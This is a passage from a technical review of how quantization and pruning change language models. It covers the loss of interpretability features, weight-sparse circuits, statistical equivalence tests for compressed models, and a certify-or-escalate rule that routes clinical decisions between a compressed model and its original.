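|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

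Down to 6 bits, rounding blurred many of Gemma's features but destroyed none. How serious the blurring is depends on how much noise a given correlation implies. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature, and v is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the feature itself, then

correlation = 1 / √(1 + v)

The blurred band runs from a correlation of 0.9, where the noise is mild (v = 0.23), down to 0.5, where the noise has three times the variance of the signal (v = 3). At 6 bits, the average correlation over all of Gemma's active features was 0.891. Since about half of them were above 0.9, the blurred ones must have averaged between 0.78 and 0.88, which means the noise had roughly 30 to 65% of the signal's variance. An auditor could probably still recognize most of these features, but would often misjudge how active they were on a particular text.

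The survival rates also depend on the threshold. For Pythia-70M at 6 bits, 80% of the features would survive with a threshold of 0.8, but only 44% with 0.95.

Duan's most striking result is that Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits while nearly a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. However, the unrounded Gemma had a perplexity of 459 on test text in blocks of 256 tokens, and still 46 with up to 2,048 tokens of context. These values are very high for a model of this quality, so something in the set-up was probably hurting the original, and rounding may have improved perplexity by partly offsetting it. Under the second procedure, even the 6-bit model had a lower perplexity than the original. Pythia's perplexity rose at every step, but at 7 bits it rose only 2.3% while the model lost 13.7% of its features, so a developer who accepted the 7-bit model on perplexity would have missed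 a substantial change.

Whether a feature survives depends largely on its strength, because rounding noise easily swamps a weak signal. When Duan sorted Gemma's features by their highest activation in the original, 92% of the strongest quarter survived at 6 bits, compared with 5% of the weakest. A simple statistical model using only measurements from the original distinguished surviving features from the others with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor could therefore estimate in advance which explanations are at risk.

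Pruning also damages the features that rounding damages. Duan deleted the smallest 16% of Gemma's weights, which raised perplexity about as much as rounding to 6 bits. Pruning pushed 61.4% of the features below the threshold, and rounding pushed 48.7% below it. The overlap between the two sets (the number of features in both divided by the number in either) was 0.79, almost exactly the largest value possible for sets of these sizes. Nearly every feature that fell below the threshold under rounding therefore also fell below it under pruning.

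Duan tested only plain rounding, with one scale for each row of a weight matrix. GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF files, which limit the effect of rounding in other ways, would probably preserve more features at the same number of bits. The 12.4% survival rate at 4 bits therefore shows that most features can be lost, but it is not an estimate for the 4-bit files people usually run.

### Why magnitude pruning does the most damage

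SparseGPT tries to minimize the expected squared change in a layer's output. Gupte and colleagues call this quantity the perturbation energy and use it to explain why some pruning methods disturb an SAE more than others. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW and the layer's input is x, it equals

ε² = E‖ΔW·x‖² = E[xᵀ ΔWᵀ ΔW x] = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ),  with Σ = E[xxᵀ]

The middle expression is a sum of products xᵢxⱼ, each multiplied by a constant that depends only on ΔW. The average of each product is therefore all we need to know about the inputs to compute the expression's average. Σ is the matrix of those averages, which is the covariance matrix when the inputs average zero. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

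When the inputs vary independently, each deleted weight adds its square times the variance of its input to the variance of the output error. Deleting a weight of 0.1 on an input with variance 100 adds 0.1² × 100 = 1.0, while deleting a weight of 0.5 on an input with variance 1 adds 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 weight because it is smaller, even though this adds four times as much error variance. Wanda would delete the 0.5 weight instead.

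Wanda still doesn't account for how the inputs vary together. Suppose both weights are removed, and the two inputs have a covariance of 9, a correlation of 0.9. The formula then adds 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 9 = 0.9 to the sum of the separate errors, for a total of 2.15 instead of 1.25. If the weights had opposite signs, the effects would largely cancel and the total would be 0.35. Of the three methods, only SparseGPT accounts for this.

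Gupte and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse the SAE's reconstruction can get. Taking "error" as the root-mean-square distance between the activations and the reconstruction, their result amounts to

error after pruning ≤ error before pruning + (1 + L) · ε

L is the furthest the SAE's output can move when its input moves by one unit. The limit includes the 1 because the activations that the SAE has to reproduce have moved, and the L because its reconstruction moves too. The limit applies only to the quality of the reconstruction, not to whether each feature keeps its meaning. It also requires L to be finite, but the Gemma SAEs in the main experiments switch features on abruptly at a cut-off, so an arbitrarily small movement of the input can cause a sizeable movement of the output. For these SAEs, perturbation energy is a useful guide but not a guarantee.

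To test the theory, Gupte and colleagues removed half of Gemma-2-2B's weights with each method and left the SAEs unchanged. Besides perturbation energy, three of their measures matter most here. Output preservation compares the model's output before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, with a score of 1 meaning no change. Shortcut removal measures how much switching off the SAE's gender features reduces a classifier's learned reliance on gender to guess people's professions. Selectivity measures whether switching off the features for one topic harms recognition of only that topic. The table gives averages for the middle layers, 9 to 17.

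| Measure | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation energy | 0 | 47.1 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| Output preservation | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Shortcut removal | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Selectivity | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning had more than twice the perturbation energy of the other methods and harmed the SAE the most, as the theory predicts. But SparseGPT had slightly less perturbation energy than Wanda and scored lower on the other three measures. Perturbation energy distinguishes magnitude pruning, which ignores the inputs, from the methods that use them, but it is too coarse to rank similar methods.

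Output preservation barely changed after pruning with Wanda, while shortcut removal fell by 21% and selectivity by 28%. Interventions that worked on the original model, such as switching off the features behind a bias, would do less on the pruned model and cause more side effects. An auditor who checked only the overall reconstruction would wrongly conclude that the SAE still worked.

### Sensitive middle layers

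Gupte and colleagues found that, averaged over all their measures, the middle layers were damaged more than the early or late ones at 25%, 40% and 50% pruning. The pattern is clearest for shortcut removal, which with Wanda fell by 13% in the early layers, 21% in the middle and 4% in the late ones. But selectivity fell by roughly a quarter to a third in all three groups, so every part of the model was damaged by at least one measure.

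Perturbation energy was lowest in the middle layers, so it does not explain the pattern. Gupte and colleagues suggest that disturbances from earlier layers carry over into the middle ones, since each layer adds its output to a running total that it passes on. This can't be the whole explanation, because even more disturbance carries over into the late layers. The researchers propose that late layers, which mostly turn finished representations into output, depend less on the details, but they acknowledge that they have no theory of this.

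Gupte and colleagues' remedy is to prune the early layers less, because the inherited disturbance starts there. Instead of pruning every layer by 50%, they pruned the first layer by 20%, raised the share steadily to 60% by the middle of the model and kept it there, so that the average was still 50%. This schedule reduced Gemma-2-2B's perplexity from 212 to 148 under Wanda and from 141 to 98 under SparseGPT. They reported only perplexity for the new schedule, so whether it also preserves the SAE's features is untested. Their own results and Duan's are reasons not to infer this from perplexity.

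### Reusing the original's SAE

Earlier results were more encouraging. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, then compared each original model's SAE with a new one trained on the pruned model. On Gemma's residual stream after layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the activations and the new one 88.3%.

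The old and new SAEs were also about equally good at changing one fact without disturbing others. The old SAE scored higher on three attributes of Nobel Prize winners, such as their field, and lower on three attributes of cities, such as their country. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so reusing the old one would be useful. But matching a new SAE shows only that retraining would not have helped much. Testing whether the old explanations still hold requires comparing the pruned model with the original. The later experiments did this and found losses.

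*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and concluded that existing SAEs remain usable on models pruned by up to 50% with Wanda. For Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance that the official SAE failed to explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. But the same pruning raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, which means it could barely predict text. An SAE can evidently reconstruct a model's activations well even when the model no longer works, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the old explanations still hold.

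Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and looked for each of the original model's features among the new ones. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a new feature were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 30% of the weights removed, 79% of Gemma 2 2B's features survived Wanda and 21% survived magnitude pruning. For Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 67% and 52%.

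These rates depend on the random seed used to train the SAEs, which has nothing to do with pruning. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model with different seeds, fewer than 4% of the features matched. They used a single reference seed to compare the original and pruned models, so part of the match may come from the shared starting point. Duan's method avoids this problem because it keeps one SAE throughout. The low match between seeds also matters for audits of the original model, because an SAE gives one of many possible descriptions of the same activity.

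Rarely active features survived much better than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% of the weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Duan found the same tendency under rounding. This may help safety audits, which often look for rare things such as signs of deception, but rare features that are also weak are still at risk.

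Compression removes influential features as readily as unimportant ones. Borobia and colleagues switched off features one at a time and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The 100 features with the best match in the pruned model had no more effect than the 100 with the worst match. A feature can also keep its direction, or stay active on the right texts, and still lose its causal role. This would explain the declines in shortcut removal and selectivity, although they could also come from features that became active on the wrong texts.

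Coarser measurements seem to hold up better than individual features. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) estimated which words each layer's activity makes a model ready to say, just before it starts to answer. They counted words about risk, illegality and refusal among the top 100 for each layer, and calculated how often a dangerous prompt had a higher count than a harmless prompt with alarming wording, where 0.5 is chance. Quantizing to 8 bits changed this score by at most 0.011 in all six models tested. Quantizing to 4 bits changed it by at most 0.006 in four of them, but the score fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B and rose by 0.086 in a version of Qwen3-4B modified to stop it refusing.

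This measure adds up evidence from many words and all layers, so errors in single activations tend to average out. Prosvirnin and colleagues also refitted it for each quantized version, which took only 100 texts. But it predicted behaviour poorly. Qwen3-1.7B gave slightly fewer harmful answers at 4 bits (18.8% against 20.4%), even though its score on the measure had fallen. Similarly, Kadadekar's quantized models stopped refusing even though they kept their refusal direction.

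### Can sparsity make a model easier to understand?

Pruning damages explanations of an existing model, but a model trained to have few nonzero weights might be easier to explain, because each neuron combines fewer inputs and researchers have fewer paths to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually during training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

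To see how a model does a task, they looked for its circuit, the smallest set of internal parts that can do the task alone. They used 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text that began with a single or a double quotation mark should end with the same kind. Their method had three steps:

1. Attach an on-off switch to every neuron and to every channel through which a layer reads or writes information.
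2. When a switch is off, hold that part at its average activation over the training data, so that it carries no information about the current text.
3. Train the switches to turn off as many parts as possible while the model still does the task with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

In sparse models, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. In the opposite test, Gao and colleagues held only the circuit's parts at their average values and left the rest of the model running, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least when parts were switched off this way.

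The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough for a person to follow. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks. A second neuron's activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, so the model outputs the matching closing mark.

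An explanation is more convincing if it predicts mistakes nobody has seen yet. In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. Gao and colleagues found that the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

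Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but they couldn't keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even a small chat model has about a billion weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes both the limit on size and the extra computation as unsolved problems.

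Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build leading models this way, and suggest using a sparse model to explain a dense one instead. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they switched the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. The effect was weaker in a test on a different task. They propose building sparse models like this for narrow but important behaviours, such as refusal or deception.

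Follow-up work has both supported the idea and raised doubts about it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim from circuits to single weights. It also cites a warning, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, that the circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful, meaning that the intact model might do the task in another way. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that holding parts at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) covers models at five levels of sparsity, with three random seeds at each level, and concludes that claims about circuits depend on how researchers extract and compare them.

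Sparse activity may make models understandable more efficiently than sparse weights. Korznikov and colleagues gave their model ordinary dense weights but let only 8 neurons per feed-forward block be active on each token. To test how understandable the neurons were, they had GPT-4o-mini describe what activates each one, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on other texts. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. The model had five layers and was trained only on simple children's stories, so it is unclear whether the approach works for models of practical size.

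Korznikov and colleagues then distilled one of these sparse blocks into an ordinary dense block with fewer neurons. Each neuron in the dense block combined about 150 of the original neurons. The sparse block had been easy to interpret because it had many neurons with narrow roles, and fitting the same function into fewer neurons meant that each one had to take on several of those roles.

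## How can a claim of equivalence be tested?

Developers often call a compressed model "near-lossless" because its average score is within a fraction of a point of the original's. Equal average performance is a weak form of equivalence, and similar test scores do not establish even that. A test has a limited number of questions, so chance can hide a real loss or create an apparent one.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

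The usual check is a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for paired results, such as two models' answers to the same questions. The test uses only the questions whose result changed from one model to the other, because questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't show which model is better. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the two models are equally accurate, each change is equally likely to go either way, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

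Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied a one-sided version of this test to compressed models. On 25,282 questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points of accuracy when it used an 8-bit format for its attention calculations and its stored record of earlier tokens. If the two versions were equally accurate, chance would produce a loss this large about once in 59,000 tests. Much of this sensitivity comes from comparing the models question by question. At an accuracy of 50% and a churn of 10%, treating the two scores as results from separate sets of questions would overestimate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

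The test can't show that the two models are equivalent. Suppose that on 200 questions a compressed model gets 12 wrong that the original got right, and 8 right that the original got wrong. A fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about 25% of the time, so the test finds no significant loss. But the measured loss is 2 points, and the data are compatible with a true loss of more than 5. Treating "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence would also favor small question sets, because they are less likely to reveal a real loss.

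### Two one-sided tests

Drug researchers faced the same problem when they wanted to show that a cheaper drug worked as well as an existing one. Their solution, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Singh applies it to compressed models. It has four steps:

1. Before running anything, declare an equivalence margin m, the largest difference in average score that still counts as equivalent.
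2. Run both models on the same n questions and count b and c.
3. Calculate the average loss D = (b − c)/n and its standard error SE = √( ((b + c)/n − D²) / n ).
4. Claim equivalence only if the 90% interval, D ± 1.645 · SE, lies entirely between −m and +m.

One of the two tests checks whether the data rule out a loss of m or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a gain of m or more. Each test has a 5% error rate, so the interval is a 90% interval, with 5% left on each side. The true difference can't be beyond both margins at once, so the chance of certifying a model that is outside them stays at about 5%.

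Combining this procedure with McNemar's test gives four possible results. The last three rows below use Kübler and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B, with a margin of 2 points.

| Compressed version | Loss (points) | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 200 questions | 2.00 | −1.67 to 5.67 | No | No |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.04 | −0.35 to 0.27 | No | Yes |
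| 8-bit attention and stored tokens | 0.79 | 0.48 to 1.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 1.37 to 2.09 | Yes | No |

The third model is worse than the original, but by less than the margin. The fourth narrowly fails even though its measured loss is below 2 points. The 200-question example doesn't justify either conclusion, so the developer needs more questions. Someone who cares only about losses can use a non-inferiority test, which ignores gains and checks only that the upper end of the interval is below m.

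The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, which can't be chosen on statistical grounds alone. Even a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 40% more errors if the original model is right 95% of the time. Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample is large enough to detect. That would be a poor rule for compressed models, because developers who tested on fewer examples would get wider margins.

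Another option is to show how the conclusion changes with the margin. *When Local Variance Optimality Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for two 4-bit quantization methods. The two were equivalent within 0.05 points of perplexity on all four models tested, but for Llama-3.2-3B that conclusion depended on the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest margin at which the data support equivalence. For the 4-bit Llama in the table, that would be 2.09 points, which readers could compare with their own tolerance.

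### How many questions an equivalence test needs

Each question adds −1, 0 or +1 to the difference between the models' scores. When the true difference is zero, the variance of that contribution is simply the churn, so the standard error is √(churn/n). Singh uses this to plan the size of a test:

n = (1.6449 + 0.8416)² · churn / m²

The first number sets the 5% error rate, and the second is meant to give an equivalent model an 80% chance of passing. When Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, the churn was 17.66%. Certifying those two versions as equivalent within 2 points would take

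n = 6.183 × 0.1766 / 0.02² ≈ 2,730

questions, and Singh had used 1,000. Because the margin is squared, a margin of 1 point would take four times as many, about 10,920.

Even Singh's figures, which are right for a non-inferiority test, are too low for an equivalence test. The formula gives an 80% chance of passing each of the two tests, but an equivalent model passes both only about 60% of the time, because an unlucky sample can push the interval over either margin. Lakens uses a version that replaces 0.8416 with 1.2816, which raises the requirement by about 39%, from 2,730 questions to about 3,780.

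Both versions assume that the compressed model is exactly as accurate as the original. If it is slightly worse, the margin minus the true loss takes the place of m. With a margin of 2 points, the test needs about 10,920 questions if the true loss is 1 point and about 1.1 million if it is 1.9 points. A model whose true loss equals the margin passes only 5% of the time, however many questions the test has.

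The formula has no term for how hard the questions are. Singh calculated these requirements from the median churn in the survey of published results:

| Test | Compressed models | Median churn | Questions for ±2 points | Questions for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Volunteers' files, 2023-era models | 14.0% | 2,164 | 8,656 |
| GSM8K | Volunteers' files, 2023-era models | 7.7% | 1,184 | 4,735 |
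| HellaSwag | Volunteers' files, 2023-era models | 4.5% | 695 | 2,777 |
| MATH | One vendor's Llama 3.1 files | 14.1% | 2,186 | 8,741 |
| GPQA | One vendor's Llama 3.1 files | 4.8% | 749 | 2,993 |
| MuSR | One vendor's Llama 3.1 files | 3.4% | 519 | 2,076 |

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is harder than MMLU. The original models had a median accuracy of 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU. Yet GPQA needs only about a third as many questions, because its churn is about a third as high.

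The number of results per test implies that Singh's MMLU figures come entirely from the older files and the GPQA figures entirely from the newer ones, which had less churn overall, so the difference between the two tests may partly reflect the files. The vendor's files alone are better evidence, and on those, MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, needs almost three times as many questions as GPQA. A developer should therefore measure churn on the two models being compared instead of taking it from the table.

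Kübler and colleagues found a way to shorten tests. They ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of them. Dropping those questions nearly halves the test but keeps 86% of the questions that 4-bit quantization flipped. This works well for detecting a loss. But for an equivalence claim about the full test, the margin has to grow as the test shrinks, and the missing 14% of flips could bias the result.

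### What published claims report

Singh used rules registered in advance to audit 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as its original. The claims came from research papers, model pages and software documentation. None included a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the numbers in the other six were measured results, not tolerances set beforehand. None came with item-level outputs for the tasks it covered, though three came with them for other tasks, so nobody else can count b and c from the published results.

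The number of questions was a smaller problem. Five claims came with too little information to assess. Of the other eleven, ten were tested on enough questions for a 2-point margin across a plausible range of churn. The GPTQ paper was borderline, with 1,838 questions against an estimated requirement of 2,010. Under Lakens's formula, the ten still have enough questions, but GPTQ falls slightly short even at the low end of the churn range. Singh had to estimate churn from other models because no source reported its own. The audit does not show that any of the claims is false.

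Results for single tasks are much less conclusive. Most comparisons in Singh's survey cover one subject or subtask, often with few questions. In the older files, 69% of comparisons, and in the newer files, 78%, showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

Singh proposes a five-line standard for anyone who claims that two models are equivalent:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
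3. Report churn beside net change.
4. State how many questions the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release the item-level outputs.

The last step costs little, since the outputs for a few thousand questions fit in a file of a few megabytes.

The standard should also require the same scoring set-up for both models, since changing only the answer filter moved one uncompressed model's score from 0.232 to 0.566 in Singh's tests. In a smaller study of that model, changing the prompt format or the filter flipped 24 to 46% of 200 school mathematics answers between right and wrong, while quantizing the model flipped 29% on average.

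Inconsistent scoring may also explain some striking results from Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026). *The Illusion of Equivalency* measures "correctness agreement", the share of questions that both models get right. It proves that if both models have accuracy α, this agreement can be anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. Two models that each score 60% may therefore both be right on as few as 20% of the questions, and churn would then be 80%. The proof is sound and is a good reason to report churn, but the paper sets no margin and runs no equivalence test.

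It also overstates the churn. Rababah and colleagues' highest agreement was 68.2%, for a 6-bit Mistral-7B on school science questions, and they treat the remaining 31.8% as the flip rate. That remainder includes the 16.4% of questions that both models got wrong. The original scored 80.8% and the quantized model 71.0%, so the churn, meaning the share of questions that only one model got right, was 80.8 + 71.0 − 2 × 68.2 = 15.4%.

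Quantization may not have caused even that much. At 8 bits, accuracy on the same test fell by 17 points for Llama 3.1 8B and rose by 10 for Vicuna-7B, but going from 8 bits to 4 hardly changed it. Since other studies found 8-bit quantization nearly harmless, the original and quantized models were probably scored using different set-ups.

### Churn and rare harms

Passing an equivalence test shows only that two models' average scores are close, so with enough questions, two models with a churn (the share of answers that flip) of 17.66% can pass. Kübler and colleagues argue against judging models by churn, because harmless changes such as using a different chip flipped 1.3 to 2.8% of answers. Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights and activations flipped 8.7% without any loss of accuracy.

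This is a good reason not to treat flips as evidence of lower accuracy. But 8.7% is at least three times the rate from harmless changes. A user who relies on individual answers can also set a limit on churn itself. For example, if the answers to 50 of 1,000 questions flip, the user can be 95% confident that churn is below about 6.3%.

For rare harms, a margin of 2 points is far too wide. If the original model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests and the compressed model to 2%, the difference is within the margin, but harmful answers are 20 times as common. The interval formula is also unreliable when few answers change. If none change, the standard error is zero and the compressed model would pass at any margin.

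An exact calculation avoids this problem. If a model's true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in about 3,000 trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A service handling a million such requests a day could still fail on 1,000 of them. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to 0.16%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

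Testing on harmful requests gives more information per trial. Suppose a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, and one request in 1,000 in real use is harmful. Then fewer than one in a million of all its replies should be harmful answers to such requests, provided that the test requests resemble the real ones, including deliberate attacks. Equivalence on a knowledge test can't replace this test, because a model can start refusing far fewer harmful requests even if the quality of its other answers doesn't drop.

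### Many tests and unfamiliar inputs

A developer who runs many tests may pass one by luck. If a model's true loss is exactly at the margin on 20 independent tests at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one. A developer who reports only the passed tests therefore needs a stricter threshold for each. *Beyond Bitwidth* (2026), a study of quantized multilingual models, applied such a correction by widening its intervals from 1.96 standard errors to 2.58 for a group of five candidates. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested 4-bit coding models for non-inferiority, with a margin of 3 points on 542 tasks. After a correction for the number of model sizes, the 3-billion-parameter model passed easily, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models narrowly failed, with p-values of 0.051 against a limit of 0.05.

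Checking results repeatedly and stopping at the first pass also makes passing by chance more likely. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a method that accounts for repeated checks roughly doubles the threshold a result must clear.

A claim that the model is equivalent on every test needs no such correction, because the claim fails if the model fails any one test. But it is hard to establish. With ten independent tests and an 80% chance of passing each, an equivalent model passes all ten only 11% of the time. Pooling the tests makes passing easier but can hide a loss on one of them. With 8-bit weights, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points overall, which was not significant, but Kübler and colleagues found a significant loss when they checked for the largest drop on a single task.

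All these calculations treat the test questions as a random sample of the inputs that matter. Suppose 10% of users write in a language missing from the test, and compression lowers accuracy by 30 points in that language and not at all in others. The true average loss is 3 points, but the test would show almost none. Adding more questions of the same kind would make this wrong result look more certain.

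A test is also less informative when its questions come in related groups than when they are independent. If 1,000 questions come in groups of ten, each about one document, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the test is only as informative as one with about 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 357 independent questions. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts non-inferiority tests to such grouped data.

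## Can a compressed model pass uncertain cases to the original?

An equivalence test can show that two models have similar average scores, but not which individual answers compression has changed. Those answers tend to have small decision margins, and software can read a compressed model's margin before anyone acts on the answer. It can therefore use the compressed model for clear cases and the original for the rest. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, call this rule certify-or-escalate. It has four steps:

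1. Run the compressed model on the case.
2. Read its decision margin, the preferred answer's lead over the runner-up.
3. If the margin reaches a threshold, accept the answer.
4. Otherwise, run the original and use its answer instead.

If the threshold is too low, the compressed model will answer cases that the original would have answered differently, and if it is too high, the original will have to answer most cases itself.

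### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, a developer runs both models on a threshold set, a sample of cases from the intended use. For each case, the developer records the compressed model's margin and whether the two models gave the same answer. Suppose n cases reach some candidate threshold and the models disagree on x of them. If the true disagreement rate among such cases is r, the probability of seeing x or fewer disagreements is

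P(X ≤ x) = Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(n, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. This probability falls as r rises. The upper limit on r is the value at which it reaches δ, the accepted risk of a wrong certificate, which is 10% for 90% confidence. The threshold passes if this limit is no higher than the target disagreement rate α. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), which uses the same calculation to decide when a reasoning model may stop early, treats it as a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the rule is unsafe and rejects that assumption only if so few failures would then be unlikely.

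When the models never disagree, the formula reduces to the earlier zero-failure calculation for rare harms. The number of accepted cases the developer needs is

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 90% confidence, certifying a disagreement rate of at most 5% takes 45 accepted cases if there are no disagreements and 77 if there is one. Certifying a rate of at most 1% takes 230 cases with no disagreements. Rare kinds of answer are therefore hard to certify. If a model answers "no" in only 30 cases, agreement on all 30 still leaves an upper limit of 7.4% on the disagreement rate for that answer.

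These numbers apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. Lazem and Teahan test 50 thresholds, so they divide δ by 50 to correct for the extra chances that one passes by luck. When they set separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" answers, they divide δ by 100, and certifying a 5% limit then takes at least 135 cases of each kind. They use the lowest threshold that passes, which lets the compressed model answer the most cases.

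### Clinical decisions at 8 and 4 bits

Lazem and Teahan tested this procedure, CERTA, on 11 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models made 2,500 yes-or-no decisions about text from published patient case reports, such as whether a passage supported a proposed answer. Half of the decisions were used as the threshold set and the other half to test the result, and no patient appeared in both halves. The table gives the share of test decisions that each compressed model could answer itself (its coverage) with a 5% target and a single threshold. NF4 is a 4-bit format that spaces its levels to suit the usual distribution of weights.

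| Model | 8-bit rounding | 6-bit rounding | 4-bit rounding | NF4, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 93.6% | 100% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 100% | 100% | 84.7% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 51.9% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 15.0% | 92.8% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 100% | 98.2% | 0% | 84.2% |
| Range over all 11 models | 99.8–100% | 80.3–100% | 0–93.6% | 82.2–100% |

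The 8-bit result shows that these decisions still work when the weights are rounded to 8 bits, but the rounding saved no memory because Lazem and Teahan kept the rounded weights in 16-bit storage. LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that does save memory, produced unusable output on two of the 70-billion-parameter models.

Coverage can be far below the share of cases where the compressed model agrees with the original. With plain 4-bit rounding, the compressed Llama-3-8B gave the same answer as the original in 70.6% of cases but could be trusted to answer only 15.0% itself, because too many disagreements had fairly large margins. Margins worked better under NF4. With separate thresholds for "yes" and "no", the compressed and original models disagreed on an average of 2.9% of accepted cases and 45.3% of escalated ones.

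To estimate the cost, Lazem and Teahan count the bits per weight of whichever model supplies the answer. If the compressed model uses k bits and has coverage C, the cost relative to a 16-bit original is

cost = (k/16) · C + (1 − C)

For Llama-3.3-70B under NF4, this gives 0.25 × 0.822 + 0.178, or about 38.4% of the resources needed to run the original model on every case. However, the formula leaves out running the compressed model on the cases it passes on. Including that raises the total to 0.25 + 0.178, or 42.8%.

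The formula also doesn't measure memory or speed. NF4 cut Qwen2.5-72B's peak memory from 146.3 GB to 43.0 GB, but a hospital that escalates even a few cases still needs access to the original. If the original runs on an outside server, those patients' data leave the hospital. NF4 also slowed the 70-billion-parameter models in these tests, from about 9 prompts per second with 16-bit weights to about 5.

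### Separate thresholds for "yes" and "no"

A single threshold controls only the average disagreement rate. OpenBioLLM-70B under NF4 met the 5% target overall, but 17.4% of its "no" answers differed from the original model's. Only 6.8% of its answers were "no", so these disagreements added little more than one percentage point to the overall rate. In this task, "no" removes a finding or answer from the output, so a wrong "no" could hide something a doctor needs to see.

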